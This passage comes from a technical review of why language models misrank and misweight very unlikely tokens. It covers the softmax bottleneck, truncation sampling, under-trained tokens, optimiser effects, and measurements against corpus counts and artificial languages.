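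Finlayson and colleagues built a sampler on this test and tried it on GPT-2. After "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives "Swift" a probability of 0.43 and the fragment "Sw" 0.0022. The sampler rejects "Sw". They think "Sw" gets its probability because its row is similar to the row for "Swift". The sampler accepts "Hanson" at 0.0017 and "Kits" at 0.0011. It also rejects the ordinary surnames "Lee" at 0.0012 and "Martin" at 0.0011, because it rejects any token that the test does not prove is possible.

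Each test requires solving a linear program with one variable per vocabulary token. Solving it with all the equations took over a minute, so typically only 20 of the roughly 700 to 1,200 equations were kept, which cut the time to about a second. Dropping equations can cause additional rejections but never additional acceptances.

They compared their sampler with the entropy-dependent cutoff of Hewitt and colleagues on 5,000 openings from web pages, after adjusting both methods to reject the same share of human-written tokens. At restrictive settings, the new sampler scored 1.8 to 2.8 points higher on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, across all four sizes of GPT-2. On GPT-2 XL, it scored 89.6 and the older method scored 87.1. When each method was tuned for its best score, neither consistently scored higher. Human raters preferred the new sampler's text by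 43% to 38% at one setting, with 19% ties, and by 48% to 47% at a stricter one.

The MAUVE score for GPT-2 XL also rose as equations were put back in, which the paper calls direct evidence that correcting for the bottleneck reduces errors. This suggests that the matrix holds some information about which tokens are implausible, beyond what their probabilities show. But the gains are small, and the human raters hardly noticed them. Such scores also depend on tokens with probabilities far above 10⁻⁷, because a sampler almost never draws the others.

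### Does the theory justify ordinary cutoffs?

The same paper explains ordinary truncation sampling using the theorem described earlier, which limits how much probability a model can misplace. If a model never underestimates a token's probability by more than a factor of *f*, a probability cutoff above 1 − 1/*f* removes every impossible token.

An underestimate by a factor of two is not extreme, since the parallelogram alone reduces "king" from 0.5 to 0.25. For *f* = 2, the guaranteed cutoff is 0.5. That would remove every token after "My name is", where GPT-2's most likely token, "David", has a probability of only 0.011. Finlayson and colleagues selected far lower fixed cutoffs for GPT-2, 0.0003 and 0.0009.

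The small cutoffs probably work because the worst case doesn't occur. The model would reach the ceiling only if it underestimated every possible token by the full factor and put all the displaced probability on a single impossible one. If it spreads the same probability over tens of thousands of tokens, each gets very little. This plausibly explains why truncation improves text, but it rests on an assumption about how models err that the theorem doesn't prove.

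### The most likely tokens can still be right

Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, argue that the bottleneck may matter much less than its name suggests. They prove that even a randomly initialised output matrix allows accurate probabilities for the *m* most likely tokens, for rather large values of *m*, and support this with experiments on random and trained matrices. They also derive an upper limit on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify. Their argument is a strong objection for text generation, where the most likely tokens are nearly all that matters, but the debate continues. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) cites their paper among others when it describes the bottleneck as partly limiting what models can express in practice, and *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token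 Distributions* (2026) fits an unconstrained low-rank model to corpus counts to bound how much of the error comes from the bottleneck.

Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* the simpler result that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token exactly the right probability in every context. If the rows of all tokens lie at different points on a circle, the hidden state needs only two numbers. When the hidden state points towards a token's row, that token is the most likely one, and lengthening the hidden state raises its probability from 1/*V* to nearly 1. But whenever "is" ranks first, its neighbours on the circle come next, whatever they mean and whatever the context. The order of the remaining tokens therefore carries no information about the context beyond which token came first.

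This only works if the rows are well placed. If a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never be higher than all of them. In the three-token model, A's row of 0.55 lies between the other two, 0.29 and 0.71, so A can never rank first. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice. Of 7 language models and 143 translation models, only 13 translation models had tokens that could never rank first, and those tokens were all noisy and infrequent.

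Contexts with many plausible continuations are harder to represent. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, consider distributions that divide the probability equally among *k* tokens and give the others nothing. To approach one of these, the hidden state must have the same dot product with *k* rows of the output matrix and a lower one with every other row. This requires those *k* rows to form a face of the smallest convex shape that contains all the rows. The hidden size must be at least 2*k* for this to work for every choice of *k* tokens from a large vocabulary, and an arrangement of points called a cyclic polytope achieves this minimum.

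By that standard, a hidden size of 4,096 is enough for any 2,048 equally likely tokens, and GPT-2 XL's 1,600 is enough for any 800. After "The", it can take over ten thousand words to cover 95% of GPT-2's probability, which is well beyond both numbers. This doesn't prove that the model's probabilities are wrong, because a language model only has to represent some sets of tokens, not every possible set. The limit also assumes ideal hidden states. If they are slightly inaccurate, the construction that Zucchet and colleagues analyse needs a hidden size larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of *V*/*k*.

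### Why this leaves the tail open

None of these guarantees covers the order of the unlikely tokens. They only require those tokens to have little probability in total, and many different orders satisfy that. Suppose the hidden state has to give 100 plausible tokens the right probabilities. This fixes about 100 combinations of its 4,096 numbers. The remaining 3,996 degrees of freedom could in principle help to order the other 128,156 tokens, but they are far too few to order them freely, and ordering them well would barely lower the loss.

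Two tokens swap places in the ranking when the hidden state crosses the plane where their logits are equal, so each achievable ranking of the vocabulary corresponds to a region between such planes. A bound on the number of regions, which Zucchet and colleagues use in a proof about storage capacity, gives fewer than 10²⁹⁰⁰⁰ achievable rankings for this model, out of about 10⁵⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible ones. Almost every ranking of the tail is therefore one that no hidden state can produce, and the set of achievable rankings is fixed once training has fixed the output matrix.

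The analyst's two tokens, "RandomRedditor" at 10⁻⁷ and "Petroleum" at 10⁻⁹, have logits that differ by the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between their rows in the output layer. If the hidden state after "My name" serves to predict "is" and "'s", that dot product could take almost any value. If the two logits were independent draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, in the middle of the range reported for GPT-2, about 28% of token pairs would differ in probability by a factor of 100 or more.

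Zucchet and colleagues also analyse a simple model of how these accidental differences arise. In this model, every training context adds a copy of its hidden state to the rows of the tokens that can follow it, and subtracts a little from all the other rows. A new context's hidden state overlaps slightly with those of thousands of unrelated contexts, and each overlap shifts the logits of the tokens associated with them. The logit of "RandomRedditor" can rise after "My name" only because many small shifts happen to add up to a positive one.

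If the stored logit gap between plausible and implausible tokens is 1, the variance of this noise is about *nk*/(*dV*) for *n* contexts with *k* continuations each. With *d* = 4,096, *V* = 128,256 and *k* = 10, storing 525,000 contexts gives a standard deviation of 0.1. If the gap is 20 nats, the standard deviation is 2 nats, which is about the low end of the spread in GPT-2's logits. This estimate is for random hidden states and an inefficient method of storing contexts. In small tests, trained output layers could hold 7 to 15 times as many contexts before they began to misidentify the plausible tokens. Real hidden states are also not random, so some overlaps come from genuine similarities between contexts. These similarities and the noise both affect a logit through the same dot product, and the logit's size is not enough to tell them apart.

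Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on text generated from the word-triple frequencies of a collection of children's stories, so they knew exactly which words could follow each pair. The model consistently gave some probability to words that could not follow. Among contexts that were equally common in training, it gave these words more probability when the context had more possible continuations. A larger hidden size helped mainly in contexts with many continuations, as the theorem would suggest. Training on the full true distribution instead of sampled words also helped mainly in those contexts, so the bottleneck was not the only cause.

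The relative principle of Hewitt and colleagues assumes that models smooth less in contexts with many plausible continuations. Zucchet and colleagues found the opposite for contexts that are equally frequent. The assumption might still hold on average if ambiguous contexts like "The" are common enough to offset the effect of their ambiguity.

### What training can learn through the output layer

Training may never find a good arrangement of rows and hidden states, even if one exists. Godey and Artzi argue that the output layer also obstructs learning, because the gradient must pass back through it to reach the rest of the network. The gradient on the logits has one component per vocabulary token. Multiplying it by $\mathbf{W}^\top$ reduces it to *d* numbers and removes the part that lies in directions where the hidden state cannot move the logits.

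They measured how much of the gradient was lost on web text for models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. The removed part had 95–99% of the length (norm) of the full gradient. The surviving part is at right angles to it, so by Pythagoras's theorem it had about 14–31% of the original length. They report cosine similarities of mostly 0.1 to 0.3 between the surviving part and the full gradient, which fits this range. Projecting onto 4,096 random directions out of 128,256 would keep about 18% of the length, so the trained matrices seem to preserve little more than chance would. A better choice of directions could preserve much more. In one Pythia model, fewer than 1,000 directions captured 70% of the gradient.

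Losing 95–99% of the gradient may do less damage than it sounds, because the percentage doesn't measure how much useful information is lost. Each gradient compares the model's distribution with the single token that came next, so even a perfect model would have large gradients on individual examples. These gradients cancel on average, so losing them does no harm.

The part that survives also pushes unrelated tokens. After a training step on the hidden state, token *i*'s logit changes roughly in proportion to

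$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{w}_y - \bar{\mathbf{w}})$$

where $\mathbf{w}_y$ is the row of the token that came next and $\bar{\mathbf{w}}$ is the model's average row. In the three-token model, suppose B comes next. If training could adjust the logits directly, it would push A down by 0.33 and C down by 0.17, so A would fall relative to C. But the hidden state is a single number, and increasing it raises the logits of A, B and C in the ratio 0.07 to 0.09 to 0.04. A rises relative to C because its row is closer to B's, even though neither of them occurred.

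For very unlikely tokens, the push through the hidden state can easily outweigh the direct push. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ that did not come next should get a downward push of 10⁻⁷. The push through the hidden state depends on the token's row in the output layer, not on its probability, so it can be thousands of times larger and go in either direction. In Llama-3.1-70B, Godey and Artzi found that the gradient component for the observed token kept the right sign after the projection. The next five to ten largest components shrank but still resembled the original. Low-probability tokens received a larger and more variable share of the gradient than before, which Godey and Artzi describe as noise.

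They did not measure how much of this noise remains in the final probabilities, and much of it may average out over many steps. The rows of **W** also get their own gradients, which don't pass through the bottleneck, so training can still correct a token's row directly when the token's errors are consistent across contexts. But for a token with probability 10⁻⁷, that correction is again only 10⁻⁷ per prediction.

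To test whether the bottleneck slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-32 model took 11 billion training tokens to reach a loss that the rank-4,096 model reached after 700 million. The differences were much smaller at realistic ranks, where doubling the rank from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the unweighted average benchmark score from 50.5 to 50.8. A low rank also restricts which distributions the model can express, so the experiment doesn't show that gradients alone caused the slowdown.

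They designed an artificial language, SpamLang, to separate the two. Each text repeats one randomly chosen symbol to the end, so every symbol after the first is certain. By the circle argument, a transformer can represent this language almost perfectly with any vocabulary size. They trained models with a hidden size of 576 on 41 million tokens and varied the vocabulary from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Training became more sensitive to the learning rate as the vocabulary grew, and at the largest sizes no learning rate they tried worked properly. A sample from the model with 16,384 symbols repeated its starting symbol correctly, while one from the model with 131,072 soon filled up with other symbols.

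The failure shows that a model may not learn a distribution even when it can represent it. It is weaker evidence that the gradient bottleneck caused the failure, because the amount of training text stayed the same while the vocabulary grew. Each symbol occurred about 40,000 times when there were 1,024 symbols, but only about 300 times when there were 131,072, which is about five of the 64-token texts per symbol. Part of the failure may have come from having too few examples to learn each symbol's row.

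## Why can rare and barely trained tokens rank too high?

Some entries in a language model's vocabulary occurred seldom or never in its training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these under-trained tokens and lists "RandomRedditor" among the confirmed cases in GPT-2 XL. They exist because developers fix the vocabulary before training, often using a different collection of text. The model still computes a logit for each of them in every context, using the token's row in the unembedding matrix. That row holds little information about where the token belongs, so its logit can be higher than that of an ordinary word that the model has learned to give a low logit in that context.

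### One pull and two pushes

Since the gradient on a token's logit is $p-y$, the gradient on its row is $(p-y)\,\mathbf{h}$, where **h** is the hidden state. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, add this up over a stretch of text and split the sum for a rare token *r* into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\text{next token is } r}(p_r-1)\,\mathbf{h}}_{\text{pull}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{next token is not rare}} p_r\,\mathbf{h}}_{\text{push}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{\text{next token is another rare one}} p_r\,\mathbf{h}}_{\text{push}}$$

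Gradient descent moves the output embedding row of *r* towards the hidden state each time *r* is the next token. At every other position, it moves the row away from the hidden state, in proportion to the probability the model gave *r* there.

An ordinary word like "Petroleum" gets many pulls, and its row comes to distinguish contexts about oil from others. A token that occurs three times gets three pulls, so its row keeps traces of three contexts. A token that never occurs gets only pushes. Its row ends up as its random starting value minus a weighted sum of hidden states from the whole training text, which carries almost no information about any particular context.

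The hidden states of most transformers share a common component, so these pushes add up instead of largely canceling, as they would if hidden states pointed in random directions. As a result, the row of a never-seen token comes to point away from the average hidden state. Earlier research attributed the shared component to rare tokens, but *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) also found it in speech models and in models that read and write single characters or bytes, so rare tokens can't be the only cause.

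Yu and colleagues tested the parts separately in a six-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, counting the least frequent 20% of the vocabulary as rare. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on positions where a rare token came next. With only the push from other rare tokens switched off, perplexity was 645, almost ten times as high as with the push from non-rare tokens switched off, so the push from non-rare tokens causes most of the harm. In another run, they left the rare tokens' rows at their random starting values throughout training. Perplexity on rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018, but overall perplexity only rose from 20.77 to 20.78, so the training loss barely depends on whether these rows are trained.

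The remedy was to weaken the pushes on a token according to how rarely it had appeared. In a further comparison, this lowered perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75 and left overall perplexity unchanged at 15.51. That is an average gain of about 1.8 nats in log probability where rare tokens did occur. This is good evidence that ordinary training makes rare tokens too unlikely where they belong, but it doesn't measure their probability elsewhere, which is what matters for "RandomRedditor" after "My name".

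### From an empty row to a high rank

Suppose (all figures here are invented) that the hidden state has a component of 4 along its average direction in ordinary contexts. A never-seen token whose row has a component of −3 along that direction and zero along all others gets a logit of 4 × (−3) = −12 in all of these contexts. A well-trained word's row has nonzero components along many directions, and these can lower its logit to −14 in a context that rules the word out. The never-seen token is then about seven times as probable as the well-trained word.

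This can change the rank a lot. If the other logits follow a bell curve centred on −14 with a standard deviation of 3, a logit of −12 is higher than about 75% of them. That puts the token at roughly rank 12,700 in GPT-2's vocabulary without any contribution from the context, not far from the 9,000 in the analyst's puzzle.

An unusual hidden state can have a much larger effect. If its component along the average direction is −1 instead of 4, the never-seen token's logit rises from −12 to (−1) × (−3) = +3. Its probability relative to a token whose logit stayed the same rises by a factor of more than three million. Every other token with a similar row also becomes more likely, regardless of its meaning.

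Training would correct this if such hidden states were common. It lowers a token's score more strongly when the model wrongly gives the token a higher probability, so the token's row would soon adjust to those contexts. I therefore expect the largest errors in contexts unlike the training text, such as strings of garbled characters.

### How far down does training push?

Under plain gradient descent, the updates that lower a token's probability shrink as the token becomes less likely, so its probability eventually almost stops falling. Most language models are instead trained with the optimiser Adam, which divides each step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. If a token's recent gradients were all tiny, this division makes the steps large again.

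*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) compared gradient descent with Adam in a small network with 4,096 vocabulary entries, half of which never occurred in training. Gradient descent left those unseen entries with an average log-probability of −13.5, or a probability of about 10⁻⁶. One common setting of Adam lowered the average to −27.4, or a probability of about 10⁻¹². Adam's updates to these entries also shrink eventually, because its divisor includes a small constant that outweighs the gradient term once the gradients are small enough.

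Adam can also push the probability of a token that does occur below its true frequency. Just after the token occurs, the running average is large, which shrinks the upward step. The average then decays during the long gap before the next occurrence, so the downward steps grow. In Kar's network, tokens that occurred in fewer than about one batch in twenty ended up with a probability roughly a fifteenth of their true frequency. A longer running average almost eliminated the bias.

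Kar used only small synthetic problems and left open whether the bias is measurable in large models. The bias depends on how many batches pass between a token's occurrences. With 4 million tokens per batch and the same Adam setting, it would become substantial only for tokens with a frequency below about 10⁻⁸.

Weight decay counteracts the push by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. A row that gets no pulls regains little of what it loses. When Kar added weight decay to Adam, the average log-probability of the never-seen entries rose from −27.4 to −20.5, which is about a 1,000-fold increase in probability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which weight decay disproportionately affected low-frequency tokens without visibly changing the overall loss.

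The effect on rank therefore depends on the training setup. Training with Adam and no weight decay probably puts never-seen tokens near the bottom of the ranking in ordinary contexts. Weight decay or a short training run can leave them above many words that the context rules out.

### Row lengths, shared matrices and padding

Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix shifts all logits equally, so the probabilities depend only on how each row differs from the average row. A token whose row equals the average gets the average logit in every context, so it can never rank first or last, even though a token that never occurs should rank last.

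Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) explain in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* why the average row moves during training. The gradients on all the rows sum to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the average where it started. Adam scales up the steps of rare tokens, so the updates no longer sum to zero and the average moves. In their models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, the average row's length grew to 40–45% of the typical row's. When they gave all tokens the same scaling, it stayed at 3–14%.

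The optimiser also changed which tokens had long rows. With standard Adam, rarer tokens tended to have longer rows, and the correlation between row length and token frequency was between −0.41 and −0.52 in these models. With equal scaling, the correlation was about +0.7, so rarer tokens tended to have shorter rows. Row length alone is therefore not a reliable way to identify rare tokens. A long row that points against the average hidden state gives a very low logit in ordinary contexts and a very high one in the unusual contexts described above.

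Some developers now remove the common drift. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the average row from every row after each training step. This keeps the mean logit at zero and is meant to prevent logits from growing large enough to destabilize training. Kar points out that it does not remove the bias against individual rare tokens.

Many models, including GPT-2, have tied embeddings, meaning they use one matrix both to embed input tokens and to predict the next token. In these models, a token's row also changes when the token appears in the context. If a token never appears in training, only gradients from the output layer and any weight decay change its row. In models with separate matrices, such as Pythia, the input vector of such a token stays at its starting value or shrinks under weight decay, while its output row keeps changing.

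Some output matrices have rows for tokens that don't exist. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens, but its output matrix has 50,400 rows. The 143 extra rows are padding and correspond to no text, but they still get logits, probabilities and ranks.

### Finding under-trained tokens

Because never-seen tokens all get similar pushes, their output rows should point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo turned this into a detector. They average the rows of some tokens that training certainly never used, such as padding, and compute each token's cosine distance from that average:

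$$C_i = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_i \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{u} \rVert}$$

**u** is the average of the reference rows. A small distance suggests an under-trained token. For models with separate matrices, they mainly used the length of the input vector instead, because it doesn't require reference tokens.

They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very likely to come next. A token counted as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. These are some of their counts:

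| Model | Tied embeddings | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | yes | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | no | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Pythia 6.7B | no | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | no | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | yes | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | no | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |

Pythia probably does well because its tokenizer and model were trained on the same text collection. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer and has three times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as GPT-2 XL. Some under-trained tokens are left over from the way tokenizers build long tokens out of shorter ones. For example, GPT-2's "TheNitrome" is a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan". Land and Bartolo traced several tokens for Swiss German dialects in the code model StarCoder2 to a single file of solutions to a word game.

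The detector seems reliable. For the open model OLMo, whose training data is public, the scores tracked how often each token occurred across the whole range of frequencies. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, of which 175 were already on the 2% shortlist. But the prompts test whether a token gets too little probability where it belongs. Confirmation therefore means that the model cannot use the token's row properly, and doesn't show whether the token ranks too high elsewhere.

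Later work has kept the basic approach. *MUTANT* (2025) added dummy tokens with zero occurrences to small Llama-style models and looked for real tokens with similar vectors. It found far fewer such tokens with a tokenizer that used the last 10% of its vocabulary for multi-word tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) warns that not every strange cluster in the output matrix comes from a lack of training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it found clusters of ethically concerning vocabulary along strong directions of the matrix, which suggests those tokens were unusually frequent in the training text.

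### Reading token frequency off the matrix

Chen's 2024 blog post *GPT2 is unigram-ist* offers more direct evidence of overestimation. Chen searched for a single vector **x** that, used in place of a hidden state, makes GPT-2's output layer reproduce the unigram distribution:

$$\text{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}) \approx \text{unigram distribution}$$

This worked well for most tokens but failed on a matrix with random weights, so training stores token frequency along a direction in the matrix. The direction appeared early in training. For a medium-sized GPT-2, the divergence between the two distributions fell from 7.78 to 0.21 within the first 100 steps and ended at 0.08.

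For the rarest tokens, however, the reconstructed frequencies were systematically too high. Below a certain frequency, the reconstruction barely distinguished one token from another. Chen suggests the model saw these tokens too rarely to form proper rows for them, and also mentions the hidden state's limited size and a possible benefit from hedging against surprises.

Part of the overestimate may come from the method. Chen fitted the vector by least squares on log-probabilities, and an imperfect fit tends to pull extreme values towards the middle, making the lowest ones too high. Chen also gave tokens absent from the sample an arbitrary small count, because their frequency was unknown. The result describes what the matrix stores. It doesn't measure the probabilities GPT-2 gives these tokens in actual text, because **x** is not a hidden state from any real context.

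### Neurons that shift or rescale the whole distribution

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes two kinds of neurons in the last layer that can individually raise or lower the probabilities of tail tokens, regardless of what those tokens mean.

Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, which moves the output towards the unigram distribution. "Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" infers that this happens because the model on average favours common tokens even more than their frequency warrants. Suppose a neuron lowers each logit by 0.3 times the log frequency. If one token is 1,000 times rarer than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 8 in any context where the neuron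 is active to that degree.

Entropy neurons change tokens' probabilities but mostly don't change their ranking. In GPT-2 Small, these neurons write mainly to about a dozen of the hidden state's 768 directions, which have almost no direct effect on the logits. Just before the output layer, a normalisation step divides the hidden state by its overall spread. A large value in one of these directions increases the divisor, which shrinks all the differences between logits by about the same factor. If a tail token is 15 nats below the top token and the factor is 0.8, the gap becomes 12 nats. The tail token keeps its rank but becomes about 20 times as probable relative to the top token.

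When GPT-2 Small reads a passage for the second time, it can predict the next token with high confidence, and one entropy neuron becomes much more active. Holding that neuron at its average value from the first reading lowered the entropy of the output by up to 70%. In repeated text, much of an unlikely token's probability may therefore come from a general flattening of the distribution that limits the loss when a confident prediction is wrong.

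*Emergent Specialization* (2025) found a small group of neurons in Pythia models that strongly influences the loss on rare tokens. Some boost these tokens and others suppress them. A follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (2025), excluded the rarest tokens from its main analysis because they behaved inconsistently. These neurons may therefore explain the probabilities of uncommon but properly learned words better than those of under-trained tokens.

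### Outlier dimensions favour common tokens

A few components of the last hidden state, called outlier dimensions, have extreme values in most contexts. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied eight models, which each had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. In Pythia 12B, setting all 36 to zero lowered the accuracy of the top prediction from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. Setting 36 random dimensions to zero had almost no effect. With only the outlier dimensions left, the model predicted 195 different tokens, most often "the".

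Five of the eight models behaved this way. Removing their outlier dimensions hardly changed OPT-13B and Gemma 9B. StableLM 12B lost much of its accuracy but predicted fewer distinct tokens rather than more.

Pythia's 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the logits of the tokens they favour as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. To predict a less common word, the model has to outweigh this boost with the other dimensions. Training strongly pushes it to do this for tokens that would otherwise take probability from the right answer, but very little for a token whose probability is already 10⁻⁷. Common tokens that make no sense in a context may therefore keep part of the boost and rank above uncommon tokens that make slightly more sense.

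The outlier dimensions are large in most contexts, so they may also make up much of the average direction that training pushes never-seen rows away from. If so, a context in which these dimensions are unusually small would lower the common tokens and raise the never-seen ones. A simple test would be to set the outlier dimensions to zero and check where the padding rows rank.

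## How large are the errors when they can be measured?

Measuring the error in a model's probability requires a reference value. Researchers have obtained reference values in four ways: by building an artificial language, by counting continuations in the training corpus, by setting tasks with a known set of valid answers, and by comparing a model's entropy with its loss. None of these methods gives a reliable value for a single token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ in ordinary text, but they show how much probability goes to the wrong continuations and which kinds of continuation get too much or too little.

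### An artificial language with known probabilities

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2-medium on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as the language that other models had to learn. The true probability of any sequence is therefore the product of its token probabilities under this source model. They used a temperature of 0.85, dividing all logits by 0.85 before the softmax, which makes the distributions somewhat sharper. They then trained new models on 1 million sequences sampled from the source and used them to score 500,000 new sequences from the same source.

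The new models gave most of the fresh sequences too little probability. An average shortfall is mathematically unavoidable, because the average shortfall in log-probability on genuine text equals the model's excess loss, which is positive for any imperfect model. The more informative findings are that the shortfall grew as the sequences became rarer and that the missing probability did not go to the most probable sequences.

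To find out where the probability went, LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sequence, one at a time, by swapping, deleting, inserting or substituting tokens. This produced 15 million sequences. The model's probabilities were about right after a few edits and too high after more. Even among sequences with the same true probability, the model underestimated the probability of genuine ones and overestimated that of heavily scrambled ones. It also overestimated the probability of most strings of randomly chosen tokens.

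When the models trained on 30 million sequences, with fresh ones in every round, the error fell at first and then levelled off above zero. The softmax bottleneck can't explain the remaining error in the GPT-2-medium learner, because that model had the same architecture as the source and could in principle have reproduced every probability. The remaining possible causes are the limited data and the training process. In the run with a fixed training set, the same kind of model learned the right probabilities for its training sequences, both common and rare, after about five passes, but its probabilities for unseen sequences stayed too low.

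This is an older result on small models, and it concerns whole sequences. A sequence can be rare without containing any unlikely tokens. One sentence from the artificial language, "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis", has a log-probability of −41.5, which is almost the same as that of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.13 each. Long sequences are rare partly because they multiply more probabilities together, and small errors on each token add up. LeBrun and colleagues checked whether this explained the pattern and found that the error on long sequences was larger than the average token error times the length.

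The artificial language is also easier to learn than a real one in some ways. The source model gives nonsense some probability, so its language has no sharp boundary between possible and impossible text. When LeBrun and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.70 to 1.15, the errors were smaller for languages that spread probability more widely. They conclude that models tend to spread probability too evenly over possible sequences. Real text may have more structure than these samples, in which case the errors on it could well be larger.

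### Counts from the training corpus

For models with a public training corpus, we can count which tokens followed a given string in the corpus. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It used 83,963 strings of 1 to 64 tokens, chosen to include both common and rare ones. It measured disagreement by total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the one counted from the corpus.

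For 20% of the strings, this distance was at most 0.0056. Most of the best-fitting strings come from templates, code or markup with only one likely continuation. Many other distances were close to 1, usually because the string occurred too rarely for its counts to give reliable probabilities. In the tenth of strings with the largest distances, the median string occurred only twice in the corpus, typically with the same continuation both times. The counts then give that continuation a probability of 1, while the model reasonably assigns some probability to others.

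Some strings had a poor fit even though they occurred at least 10,000 times. Among these, the 12-billion-parameter model fitted worse when the continuations in the corpus were more varied, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the entropy of the continuation counts and the distance. The table shows three of the worst cases. Its last two columns convert each entropy into the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy.

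| String | Occurrences | Distance | Equivalent choices, corpus | Equivalent choices, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<type>` | 18,562 | 0.77 | 47 | 970 |
| `@Expose private String` | 14,151 | 0.79 | 310 | 1,000 |
| `ISI` and a blank line | 33,697 | 0.76 | 300 | 690 |

In each case, the model's distribution was much more spread out than the corpus's. Part of the gap may come from the test giving the model each string, such as `<type>`, with nothing before it. Pythia's training text was cut into windows of 2,049 tokens, so only about nine of the 18,562 occurrences would have been at the start of a window. Everywhere else, the model could use the preceding text to narrow down the next token, so it had little training in predicting without that text. This would also explain why, among the frequent, varied strings, the model fitted longer ones better (a correlation of −0.70). The paper itself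 suggests that longer inputs may let a transformer express more kinds of distribution.

The same study tested whether the output layer's limited rank explained the misfits. It replaced the transformer with 2,560 freely adjustable numbers per string, matching the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and fitted these numbers and an output matrix to the counts. The result matched the counts far better than any trained Pythia model, so limited rank alone doesn't explain the misfits. But Pythia makes about 300 billion predictions in training, and the paper doesn't establish whether the fit would remain this good with many more strings. Like ordinary training, the fit also minimised cross-entropy, which depends little on whether the tail is in the right order.

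The study compared training runs that used different starting weights and data orders. For the 70-million-parameter model, two runs differed from each other more, on average, than they differed from the counts. For the two larger sizes tested, the runs were closer to each other than to the counts, so some of the error is systematic and averaging over several runs wouldn't remove it.

Total variation distance measures how much probability is misplaced overall, but an error on a single tail token barely changes it. Raising one token's probability from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ changes the distance by about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Also, 20,000 recorded continuations of a string are far too few to tell those two probabilities apart.

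### Tasks with a known set of valid answers

A third approach compares the model with a list of acceptable answers. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models and distinguished two kinds of error. An order error occurs when an invalid token has a higher probability than a valid one. A shape error occurs when token probabilities are not proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with each token. They point out that this differs from the usual notion of calibration. If people name California more often than Wyoming, a model of human text should too, but here that counts as a shape error.

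To separate ranking errors from shape errors, the researchers used a cutoff that keeps as many top-ranked tokens as there are valid tokens at each step. The cutoff is set using only the number of valid tokens, not their identities, so it succeeds only if the valid tokens rank first. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, this cutoff and a suitable temperature produced all the states evenly and nothing else. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, and its errors were entirely in the shape of the distribution.

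Results were more mixed for random digits. Across four model families, the cutoff often scored close to perfect when any digit was allowed, but fell clearly short when the prompt also restricted the sum. Which digits are valid then depends on arithmetic, and the models ranked some invalid digits above valid ones. So a model can rank the same tokens well in one task and badly in another.

Errors in the relative probabilities of the top-ranked tokens make the tail matter more. Suppose the ten digits are the only valid tokens and rank highest, and each token's probability is a fixed multiple of the one ranked above it. To keep 99% of the probability on the digits, that multiple can be at most 0.63. The digits are then as varied as an even choice among 5.6 of them, and a sequence of three digits is as varied as an even choice among about 18% of the 1,000 possible sequences. Raising the temperature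 makes the digits more equally likely but moves probability to invalid tokens, which get about 35% of it when the multiple is 0.9. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that under this kind of decay, the loss of variety grows exponentially with the number of choices.

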